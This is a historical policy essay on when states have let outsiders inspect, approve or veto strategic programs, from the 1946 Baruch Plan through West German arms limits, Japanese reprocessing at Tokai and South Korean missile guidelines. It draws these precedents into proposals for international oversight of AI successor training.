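# When States Have Let Outsiders Inspect or Veto Strategic Programs, and What It Means for AI Successor Training

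## What it means to give outsiders a say over a national program

Governments seldom let foreigners decide what happens inside their weapons plants, reactors or laboratories. International law treats states as equals, with no authority over each other's territory, and governments are especially unlikely to share control of a program they think vital to their security or economy. Since 1945, however, governments have several times agreed to give outsiders a say. The Soviet Union and the United States stationed inspectors at the gates of each other's missile plants. Japan had to negotiate with Washington before it could run a nuclear plant of its own. Governments have also refused such arrangements, sometimes after years of talks.

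A few states have let outsiders block work they thought vital. Far more have accepted inspection, which leaves the decision about the work with the state. Their reasons for agreeing are harder to establish. These precedents matter beyond the history of arms control because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would make the training of new AI systems depend on foreign or international consent.

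### Four degrees of outside authority

A state can give outsiders anything from a right to information to outright ownership. Four degrees are worth keeping apart:

1. A duty to report obliges a state to tell others what it has or what it is doing. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must declare any chemical weapons they hold to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that oversees the treaty.
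2. An inspection right lets outsiders enter and examine a site, without any power to forbid what goes on there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit civilian nuclear plants in this way, to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons.
3. Outside approval means that an activity may go ahead only after a foreign state or an international body has consented. In 1977 Japan needed American agreement before it could reprocess American-supplied fuel (that is, extract plutonium from it) at its new plant at Tokai.
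4. Prohibition or ownership takes the activity out of the state's hands, through a ban or through transfer to an international body. The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946, would have had an international authority own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security.

Outsiders can have the right to inspect a program without having the right to approve it. The IAEA has rather little control over the programs it inspects, though people who want an international body to control a technology often ask for "an IAEA" for it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, points out that the agency inspects and weighs evidence but has no authority to intervene or punish. When it found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations in the 2000s, it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and sanctions and a long negotiation followed. Throughout, the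 Iranian government decided whether to run the centrifuges.

When a program needs outside approval, the work waits by default while the state and its approvers disagree, whereas a state subject only to inspection can continue the work while it disputes a finding with its inspectors.

The degrees rank how much of a decision passes to outsiders, which is different from how much a government minds losing it. A government that accepts a ban decides once and knows what it is giving up, and if its rivals accept the same ban, it also knows what it gets in return. A government that needs outside approval cannot know in advance whether it will get it, and whoever grants approval can use each new request to ask for something else, so some governments might well prefer the ban. Real agreements also mix the degrees, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by combining a prohibition with declarations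 and inspections.

### Two senses of "veto"

In international politics, "veto" usually refers to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block a non-procedural decision by voting against it. A permanent member can use this power to stop the United Nations from acting against that member or a friendly state. Wasil gives the example of Syria. The OPCW found Syria in breach of the chemical weapons treaty in 2021 and suspended its privileges, but stricter measures failed in the Council, where Russia backed Syria.

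An outside veto is the power of a foreign state or an international body to block an activity inside another state. It exposes a government to outside decisions, whereas the Security Council veto protects a government from them.

An outside veto over a national program is easy to confuse with the Security Council veto because the two come up in the same disputes and the same parties often hold both. In 1946 American negotiators wanted to give an international authority a veto over national atomic work, and they also wanted to stop permanent members from using their Security Council vetoes to escape punishment for breaking the rules. A description of that debate as "about the veto" could refer to either. If a state ignores a refusal, the other parties may well take the matter to the Security Council, where a permanent member can block action against itself, so an outside veto is much harder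 to enforce against one of the five permanent members than against any other state.

### Four questions for each case

A description of what a state ceded has to name both a degree of authority and an activity. For instance, "Japan accepted an American veto over its nuclear program" would be too broad, because the United States had a say only over certain activities involving particular fuel.

The power of consent may rest with a single foreign government, a committee that votes, a body that requires unanimity, or an international staff applying technical rules. A state gives up less control if it has a seat on the deciding body.

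Governments that give outsiders a say also reserve things for themselves, such as exempt sites, permitted quantities, a right to cover sensitive equipment, and a right to leave. These reservations can appear in an agreement's definitions, annexes and side letters as well as in its main text. Some are so large that taking them into account changes the conclusion about what the state ceded.

What did the state get in return? The exchange was unusually clear in the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Elsewhere the return may be fuel, military protection, or the same restraint from a rival. The evidence is weakest on this question. Governments give different reasons to different audiences, and what one side describes as a benefit, such as continued protection, the other may have experienced as a threat to withdraw that protection.

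### Consent, ratification and withdrawal

Nearly all such arrangements rest on consent, at least formally. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980 and largely restates older custom, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it.

A state often consents to a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, formally confirming its acceptance after obtaining any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that approval is a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it. Otherwise, a state that has signed but not ratified is only obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. After a treaty enters into force, its parties must carry it out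 in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

Consent can be valid even when it is reluctant. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was procured by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter, but lawyers generally read this as covering only armed force. A government that signs because it would otherwise lose its reactor fuel or its military protector has therefore consented. By agreeing once to a procedure for outside approval, a state also consents in advance to refusals it might never have accepted one at a time.

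A treaty binds a state less firmly than the word "binding" suggests. A state may leave in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, the presumption is that a state may not leave unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies that it may. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

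*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer 2012) describes how North Korea ran into this presumption in 1997, when it tried to quit the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General took the position that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. In 2000, North Korea submitted a long-overdue report under the treaty.

Many treaties have exit clauses. Helfer cites a random sample of 142 agreements in which 60 percent had one, although more than half of the security agreements did not. The typical clause requires six or twelve months' notice but no reasons, and the notice is generally a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are among the few that require an explanation, but they generally let the departing state judge whether its explanation is good enough. Under the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet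 Union on missile defenses, either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States used that clause to leave in 2002. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, has a similar clause.

This is the main reason a state can usually take back a power it has ceded. Another is that a state can ignore the exit rules and stop complying. It remains a party in breach, and other parties may then suspend their own obligations towards it, but inspectors cannot force their way into a locked site.

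Some commitments are even less binding. The 2015 Iran deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so the convention's rules on withdrawal did not apply when the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

States use these exits less often than they could. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 across 5,416 multilateral agreements, concentrated in 191 of those agreements, or 3.5 percent. The consequences of leaving may be part of the reason. A departing state must comply fully with the treaty until the notice period ends, and it remains answerable afterwards for earlier breaches. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that the other members of an abandoned treaty later ratify fewer agreements with the state that left.

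Who inside the state may take the power back is sometimes contested. The conventional view in the United States is that a president acting alone can withdraw from a treaty. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that presidents have no general power to do so. The Supreme Court left the question open when it declined to review President Carter's termination of a treaty with Taiwan.

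A state that withdraws regains its legal freedom, but not everything else it gave up. Inspectors still know what they learned inside its plants, destroyed missiles have to be rebuilt, and a program that waited three years for consent cannot recover that time.

### Successor training and recursive self-improvement

A modern AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a vast set of numbers inside the model until it does well on large amounts of data and practice tasks. Until recently, people did every step of making a better model, which meant deciding what to try, writing the code, running experiments, interpreting the results and then committing a great deal of computing power to the most promising design.

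AI now does a growing share of AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, and that the company aimed to have, by March 2028, an automated researcher that could set its own research questions. People still made most of the decisions about which problems mattered and which results to trust.

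Successor training begins when AI systems design and train the next, more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. There is no sharp line where it starts. Recursive self-improvement is successor training repeated, so that each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" a little more broadly, for the point at which a system can design and develop its own successor without human help, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. The fear is that AI systems' abilities could then grow faster than people can test or correct them, and that small faults in one generation could compound in later ones.

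*Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026), called for an international organization that could make it possible to slow the most advanced AI development when needed. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing that development, and a way to verify that developers in other countries had done the same. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

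### The choice of cases

The historical evidence comes from eight cases, from the atomic plan of 1946 to the limits on Iran's centrifuge research. In each, a government had reason to regard the activity as important to its security or economy, and outsiders gained or sought at least a right to inspect it. Each case also left treaty texts and other records detailed enough to show who could decide what. Most concern weapons or technology close to weapons, but the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is included because its members vote on one another's requests to keep using banned substances.

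Several of the cases are failures or refusals. The Baruch Plan never took effect. In 2001, after years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons. Without these cases, the successes would be nearly impossible to interpret. If every accepted agreement offered the state something in return, that would explain little unless we also knew whether the rejected agreements did.

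Imposing inspections on a country is different from getting its consent. After its defeat in 1991, Iraq had to admit weapons inspectors under Security Council resolutions, which shows what a victorious coalition can demand but little about what a government will accept. West Germany in 1954 is a borderline case, since the Allies had occupied it, but its government negotiated the limits on its arms and got something in return.

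Eight cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. Arms control of any kind is rare, partly because a state that opens itself to inspection may also expose its weaknesses. The record also overrepresents proposals that reached negotiation. If a government privately refused to ever discuss foreign inspectors, there may be no draft treaty, so even a set of cases that includes refusals probably makes states look more willing than they are.

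## The Baruch Plan: international ownership of atomic work, 1946

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the most dangerous atomic work in every country, including its own, under an international authority. No government has made a more far-reaching offer of this kind. The Soviet Union did not accept the American offer.

The offer followed from a commitment the United States had made in November 1945, when it joined Britain and Canada in declaring that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject, and in January 1946 the General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with twelve member states. The Commission could recommend a treaty but not impose one.

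The United States now needed a position to take there. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants to work out a plan. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and their best-known scientist was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their work became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

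### Why inspection would not be enough

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious scheme of banning atomic weapons, letting each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and sending inspectors to check. They had begun with this idea.

Their main objection was that peaceful and military work are the same for much of their course. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for a bomb. This is a problem of distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. In a nationally owned plant, inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended to do with the material, with only the government's word as assurance.

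Inspection also posed large practical problems. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. Yet few able scientists would want a career checking other people's work for bad faith. The consultants expected Americans to resent such visitors as much as anyone else would. They also thought suspicion would reinforce itself, because a government that feared its rival was cheating would have a reason to start secret work of its own.

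The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body may mine uranium, then a national uranium mine is illegal whatever its owner plans to do with the ore, and inspectors need only find the mine. The same applies to a plutonium reactor. Inspection remained vital, but international ownership made it manageable. This depended on there being a single material to control. As the consultants understood the physics, nobody could make atomic explosives or power on a large scale without uranium.

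### What the Authority would own and what it would license

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. It would do the following itself, and nobody else could lawfully do it:

- mine and refine uranium and thorium, and own the stockpiles;
- enrich uranium;
- run the reactors and separation plants that produce plutonium;
- carry out research on atomic explosives.

The last item was there because the consultants wanted the Authority to be the first to learn of any new route to a bomb. They thought a pure police force would soon fall behind the people it was policing.

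Everything else would stay in national or private hands, much of it subject to outside approval. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design to the Authority, obtain a license, and lease the fuel. Power reactors would follow later on similar terms, with closer checks on their design and construction. The use of radioactive tracers in medicine and science would need almost no restriction.

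Part of this boundary rested on a mistake. The plan called for the leased fuel to be "denatured", or treated so that it could run a reactor but could not readily make a bomb. The consultants thought that a government diverting the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, points out that such denaturing is not technically possible. The category of safe work was therefore smaller than the plan assumed. The consultants expected the boundary to move and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it, so a government that joined would have accepted controls without knowing how far they would later extend.

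The plan also prepared for its own collapse by spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants on theirs to take over.

The plan left how the Authority would answer to governments for later negotiation. The question mattered a great deal in Moscow. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such organization to be American in practice.

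### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's proposals, and he made changes. His speech to the Commission on June 14, 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full, kept the Authority and most of the consultants' reasoning but added punishment for violations.

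Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants, or running a dangerous project without a license. He also wanted to stop any country from using its Security Council veto to protect a violator. He argued that once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought that left too little time for a long debate.

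Several Americans thought Baruch was wrong to make an issue of the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that the Security Council veto would hardly matter if the control system broke down, because cooperation at the United Nations would break down with it. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued in September 1946 that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, whatever the Council did. This seems right as far as it goes. The real sanction against a great power was war, though Baruch's clause would have made it easier to organize a lawful collective response.

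Baruch also softened the language on ownership. The consultants had wanted the Authority to run every uranium mine. His speech put uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion" and left the form of control to depend on the type of deposit. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, but the speech was vaguer than that.

### Who would give up what first

Under the American plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after international controls were in place. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them, then move on to production plants and finally to explosives. The United States would release its secrets in parallel stages, beginning with the theoretical knowledge other delegations needed to judge the proposals and ending with how to build the bomb.

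Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once an adequate system was working and the punishments were in place, but he gave no date. The Acheson committee had also written that the plan did not require the United States to stop production when the Authority began work. The consultants assured readers that if the arrangement failed during the transition, most of the important plants would still be on American soil. The United States was offering to give up its monopoly eventually, but it would keep its bombs, its factories and much of the say over timing until late in the process.

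Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on June 19 by proposing that disarmament come before controls. Under his treaty, all parties would renounce atomic weapons, stop producing them, and destroy existing stocks within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. One committee would organize the exchange of scientific information, and another would consider how to prevent harmful uses, including methods of control and sanctions.

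The other delegations mostly sided with Baruch. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had spoken in support of his statement. In late July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national governments alone and said the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also said the delegates greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

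### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position changed in the autumn. Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors in October that their delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes what followed, using cables from Stalin's papers. On November 7 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked permission to propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the framework of the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. Molotov also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

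Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, and the Commission voted on December 30. Ten members voted for a report containing the American principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report recommended a single treaty covering both the ban on weapons and the controls, with no veto to protect violators. It also recommended that the Commission decide when each stage of the transition was complete, which would have given control of the timetable to a body where the United States had just won ten of twelve votes.

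In this vote, the Commission only adopted a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place the vote in the Council itself. The plan went no further, and in March 1947 the Council asked the Commission for a second report. The IAEA, founded a decade later, never received a monopoly on dangerous atomic work.

### Explanations of the failure

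Both sides' objections to the order of steps were reasonable. With only one side armed, it was very hard to find a sequence that protected both. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey of Soviet resources as a feature of Baruch's version, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, so returning to their text would not have removed the problem. Gromyko's order was no better for the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building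 some.

Soviet secrecy made this worse. A map of Soviet mines and laboratories could also have served as a list of targets, and while the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, several American generals and writers called for a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Stalin's approval of inspection in November 1946 seems to count against this explanation, but according to the Wilson Center's account, it should not be given much weight. Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from the bomb, and for that he needed an alternative that sounded reasonable.

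Stalin also wanted a bomb, and had ordered a crash program in August 1945, months before Lilienthal's group first met. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. A diplomat's recollection after forty years is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time.

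Because of the American monopoly, officials in Washington also had their own reasons not to compromise. Many saw the bomb as a source of diplomatic leverage and a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and they expected to stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three years after the Commission's vote.

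It is unclear whether the American offer was sincere. Lilienthal's consultants apparently believed in their plan. Baruch and his team were willing to accept international control if it came without substantial American compromises, and the historian Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch designed his version as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe place the shift away from sincerity later, and write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for show. Meanwhile, the United States was secretly trying to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium. Stalin never accepted the plan, and none of this proves that Washington would have backed out if he had.

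### Could it have succeeded?

The main argument that this was a missed chance is how much the two sides had agreed on by December. The Soviet Union had accepted permanent international control and majority decisions by inspectors. Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. If Wallace and Lippmann were right that the veto clause had little practical value, Baruch could have dropped it and lost almost nothing. He may have kept it because he had oversold it to the American public and could no longer back down. On this view, a more flexible negotiator might have got a treaty.

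But the December agreement covered less than it appeared to. On the day of the vote, Gromyko was still asking for an early ban on atomic weapons, while the majority wanted the ban only as part of a complete control treaty, so the dispute over who went first was unresolved. Molotov had also proposed inspection bodies under the Security Council, not an Authority that would own the mines and run the plants, which Lilienthal's consultants had thought indispensable.

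Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. They think better policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They can imagine a different outcome only under very different conditions, such as two powers with equal arsenals, or leaders far more worried about an arms race. They also mention one historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

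Their conclusion is more persuasive than the missed-chance view, though it relies on a Soviet record that they admit historians have studied much less than the American one. The official American plan never offered to halt bomb production as a first step, so there is no direct evidence of how Stalin would have responded to such an offer.

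## Allied vetoes over West German arms, Japanese reprocessing and South Korean missiles

Allies have accepted outside vetoes that rivals would not. The Baruch Plan failed to put two rivals under one authority, but in 1954 West Germany gave other governments a say over which weapons its factories could make. Japan needed American consent to reprocess fuel the United States had supplied. From 1979 to 2021, South Korea kept its ballistic missiles within limits it had agreed with Washington.

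### West German arms, 1954

By 1954 the Western allies wanted German soldiers to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, but France wanted guarantees against Germany first. West Germany was still under occupation, and the occupying powers had kept control of its disarmament, as *The Organisation of Collective Self-Defence* records. After a plan for a joint European army collapsed, the governments signed agreements in Paris on October 23 that ended the occupation and brought West Germany into NATO and an older alliance, the Brussels Treaty, which became the Western European Union (WEU). The WEU's other members were Belgium, Britain, France, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

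Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) includes Protocol III, which limits German arms, along with the protocol's later amendments. Formally, the limits were West Germany's own idea. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had declared them in London three weeks earlier, and the other members noted his declaration and recorded their agreement.

Adenauer promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons in its territory. The protocol contained no procedure for lifting this ban. He also promised not to manufacture a second group of weapons:

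- long-range and guided missiles, apart from small anti-aircraft missiles with a range of up to 32 kilometers;
- influence mines, which are naval mines that a passing ship can set off without touching them;
- warships of more than 3,000 tons, submarines of more than 350 tons, and warships with unconventional engines;
- bombers for strategic purposes.

For this second group, the protocol required outside approval. West Germany had to ask for a change, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe had to recommend it on military grounds, and the WEU's council had to approve it by a two-thirds majority. With all seven members voting, that meant five votes, including West Germany's own. France could not block a request alone, but the NATO commander could by making no recommendation. An American officer always held that post, so the United States, which was not a WEU member, arguably had the strongest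 veto.

Adenauer promised only not to manufacture atomic weapons on West German soil, although the introduction to *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) in German History in Documents and Images describes West Germany as renouncing their development, production and use. The historian Jenny Raflik describes in *Arms control* how France and West Germany explored what this promise left open. In 1957 their defense ministers signed a secret agreement on military research that extended to atomic work, and the French minister later proposed that German researchers work in French laboratories. The WEU learned of the arrangement only afterwards.

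Protocol IV set up an Agency for the Control of Armaments to check that West Germany kept its promises and that no member held more arms on the European mainland than agreed. On paper its inspection right was strong, since inspectors were to come at irregular intervals and have free access on demand to plants, depots and accounts. They examined finished weapons and components, but not manufacturing processes or civilian goods. If they found banned production, the council could decide by majority vote what to do.

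According to Raflik, the agency had only about twenty experts, who worked mostly from questionnaires and made visits in teams of three after notifying governments in advance. In May 1960 a British minister assured Parliament that the agency had found no forbidden production in West Germany. When another member asked about surprise visits to private arms factories, the minister said he believed West Germany had not yet ratified the convention that would permit them (Hansard, 1960). The agency's finding is therefore weaker evidence of compliance than it sounds, though nothing in the later record suggests that West Germany was cheating.

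In return, West Germany regained its sovereignty, joined NATO and received a promise from the other WEU members to give it all the military help in their power if anyone attacked it in Europe. Britain also made an unusual concession, promising to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the mainland and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of its allies except in an acute overseas emergency. It decided to withdraw forces three years later despite this promise.

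### How the German limits ended

West Germany began asking for changes almost at once. The council allowed guided anti-tank missiles in May 1958, a training ship of up to 5,000 tons that October, and anti-aircraft missiles of any size a year later. According to Hansard (1959), those were the only three requests West Germany had made by December 1959, and the council had approved them all. In 1961 it permitted influence mines and eight destroyers of up to 6,000 tons. By October 1963 it had raised the general limit on submarines to 450 tons, and that month it made an exception for six of up to 1,000 tons. By 1973 the council had amended the lists on nine dates.

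The veto may have limited West German requests even though nobody appears to have used it. A request needed the NATO commander's backing before it could pass, so an unwelcome one could have been dropped without a vote. West German officials may also have asked only for what they expected to get.

The allies loosened the limits because they came to need German weapons more than they feared them. Edward Heath, then a British minister, told Parliament that the restrictions were "not immutable" and that the new destroyers would help West Germany meet NATO's plans, to which it had committed all its operational warships (Hansard, 1961). R. A. Butler, the Foreign Secretary, gave the same reason for all six sets of amendments up to 1963 (Hansard, 1963). West Germany had also been slow to rearm, completing its planned twelve divisions only at the end of 1963. By then, according to Raflik, France was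 more worried about Britain sending too few troops to the continent than about Germany raising too many.

According to Hansard (1980), the council unanimously cancelled the remaining limits on warships in July 1980. It cancelled those on missiles and bombers in June 1984. Some West Germans wanted to keep them. Reents (1984), in *Nichtaufhebung der WEU-Rüstungsbeschränkungen*, a parliamentary motion from the Green party, called the limits a useful signal of restraint on an overarmed continent. The motion also objected to the argument that the limits discriminated against West Germany, because the same argument could one day apply to nuclear weapons. The council voted the day before the West German parliament was due to discuss the matter.

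That October the WEU's ministers judged that most of the agency's control work had become superfluous. In the Western European Union's *Document on institutional reform of WEU* (1984), they agreed to end the remaining controls on conventional weapons by January 1986 and to keep those on atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The protocol lasted until the members denounced it in 2010 and 2011, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol No.III on the Control of Armaments* (1954). Germany had already renounced atomic, biological and chemical weapons again in the 1990 treaty that preceded reunification.

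### Japanese reprocessing and the Tokai plant

Under a 1968 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, Japan could reprocess American-supplied fuel only after the two governments jointly determined that safeguards could be applied effectively. Although the wording suggests a technical test, the United States could veto reprocessing by declining to join in the determination.

The clause became important in 1977, when Japan was about to start its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, and Jimmy Carter had just become president. Carter wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere because the plutonium it yields can be used in bombs. Japan was then importing 75 percent of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states, according to the U.S. State Department briefing paper *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*. The 1973 oil embargo was still recent, and the Japanese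 government wanted plutonium to fuel advanced reactors that would reduce the country's dependence on imports.

American negotiators first asked whether the plant could run on a modified process that would never produce pure plutonium, and a joint group of experts spent two weeks in Japan that summer studying the options. A July 1977 memo in the National Security Archive lists the wider policy goals Washington hoped a settlement would serve, including discouraging the use of plutonium in ordinary reactors and preventing an early buildup of stockpiles. Japan opposed the modifications, and by the end of August the United States had dropped them as a condition of starting the plant.

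Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador in Tokyo, did much to bring this about. According to The Japan Times (2003), which drew on declassified documents, he told Carter that stopping the plant would damage relations with Japan and urged a quick compromise. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance* gave the negotiators a fallback. Under it, Japan could start the plant as designed, but with limited fuel, and would later carry out a major experiment in coprocessing, which keeps uranium and plutonium mixed together.

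Under the settlement of September 1977, Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel, with provision for continuous IAEA inspection. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, it would store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel, which meant delaying a planned conversion plant. In a cable of August 31, held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the American embassy predicted that this decision would be very unpopular in the company in charge of both the reprocessing and conversion plants, and that it could hurt the governing party around Tokai. Japan's negotiators made it a condition that they would still have enough plutonium for research on advanced reactors.

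Because of the limit, Japan had to keep returning for U.S. consent, and the two governments extended the arrangement through April 1981. The U.S. State Department's *Tokai-Mura Negotiations Text of Notes* (1981) shows that in January 1981 Washington let the plant process another fifty tons in exchange for a Japanese promise to take no steps towards a second reprocessing plant before June.

### From case-by-case to advance consent

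American officials had been arguing about whether Japan should still need U.S. approval each time it reprocessed. By 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's representative on nonproliferation, wanted to drop that requirement. According to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*, opponents in the White House warned that reprocessing by countries like Japan would create a surplus of several hundred tons of plutonium by 2000.

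Ronald Reagan settled the argument in Japan's favor. In July 1981 he announced that the United States would not hinder civil reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programs where it posed no proliferation risk. That October, the *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) let Tokai run at its full design capacity of 210 tonnes a year. Japan agreed to mix the separated plutonium with uranium before using it in reactor research. This gave the United States part of what it had sought in 1977, though the mixing would happen later in the process. Both governments said that work to improve safeguards should not unduly hamper the plant's normal operation.

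The United States and Japan meant to agree on permanent terms by the end of 1984, but a new cooperation agreement did not take effect until 1988. It gave Japan long-term advance consent to reprocess, replacing separate decisions on each batch of fuel. American critics thought this gave away too much. Senator John Glenn had already opposed making "an exception for Japan" in the early 1980s, according to National Security Archive (2019). The Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, testimony against the new agreement, argued that measurement errors of about one percent would, over the agreement's life, leave enough plutonium unaccounted for to make hundreds of bombs.

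The main reason for the change was the alliance. Mansfield called the controls a thorn in Japan's side that the United States should remove completely, and Reagan's officials put good relations first. Japan had also made consent easier by staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and helping the IAEA develop better safeguards at Tokai. But the worry about stockpiles was reasonable. By 2018 Japan had about 48 tons of plutonium, and National Security Archive (2018) describes a more critical American attitude to reprocessing from the Obama presidency onwards. By then the United States had much less leverage, because it had given its consent decades earlier.

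### South Korean missiles, 1979 to 2021

South Korea began developing missiles in the early 1970s and first tested one successfully in September 1978. It wanted American technology to develop them further. Under a classified 1979 understanding, the United States provided the technology and South Korea agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometers and a payload of 500 kilograms, according to Janes. Both limits were necessary because a missile with a lighter warhead can fly farther.

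The understanding set a ceiling that the two governments raised together, which gave Washington a veto over anything above it. South Korea did not have to submit each design for approval.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | South Korea sought American missile technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime |
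| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | North Korea had launched a long-range rocket |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea had carried out its sixth nuclear test |
| 2020 | 800 km | None | The two governments freed solid-fuel space rockets |
| 2021 | None | None | The two presidents ended the guidelines |

Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* dates the first revision of the limits to 1997, but the Arms Control Association puts it in 2001, when South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports. Joining was a condition of the new terms, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. The United States therefore loosened a bilateral limit in exchange for South Korea's support for a multilateral one.

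Most of what followed was a response to North Korea. Missiles with a range of 800 kilometers could reach all of North Korea from Daegu, in southern South Korea (Carnegie Endowment, 2020). Each North Korean advance made it harder for Washington to justify the limits on South Korea and made a stronger South Korean arsenal more useful to the United States. When the guidelines ended in May 2021, President Moon Jae-in presented the decision as proof of a solid alliance.

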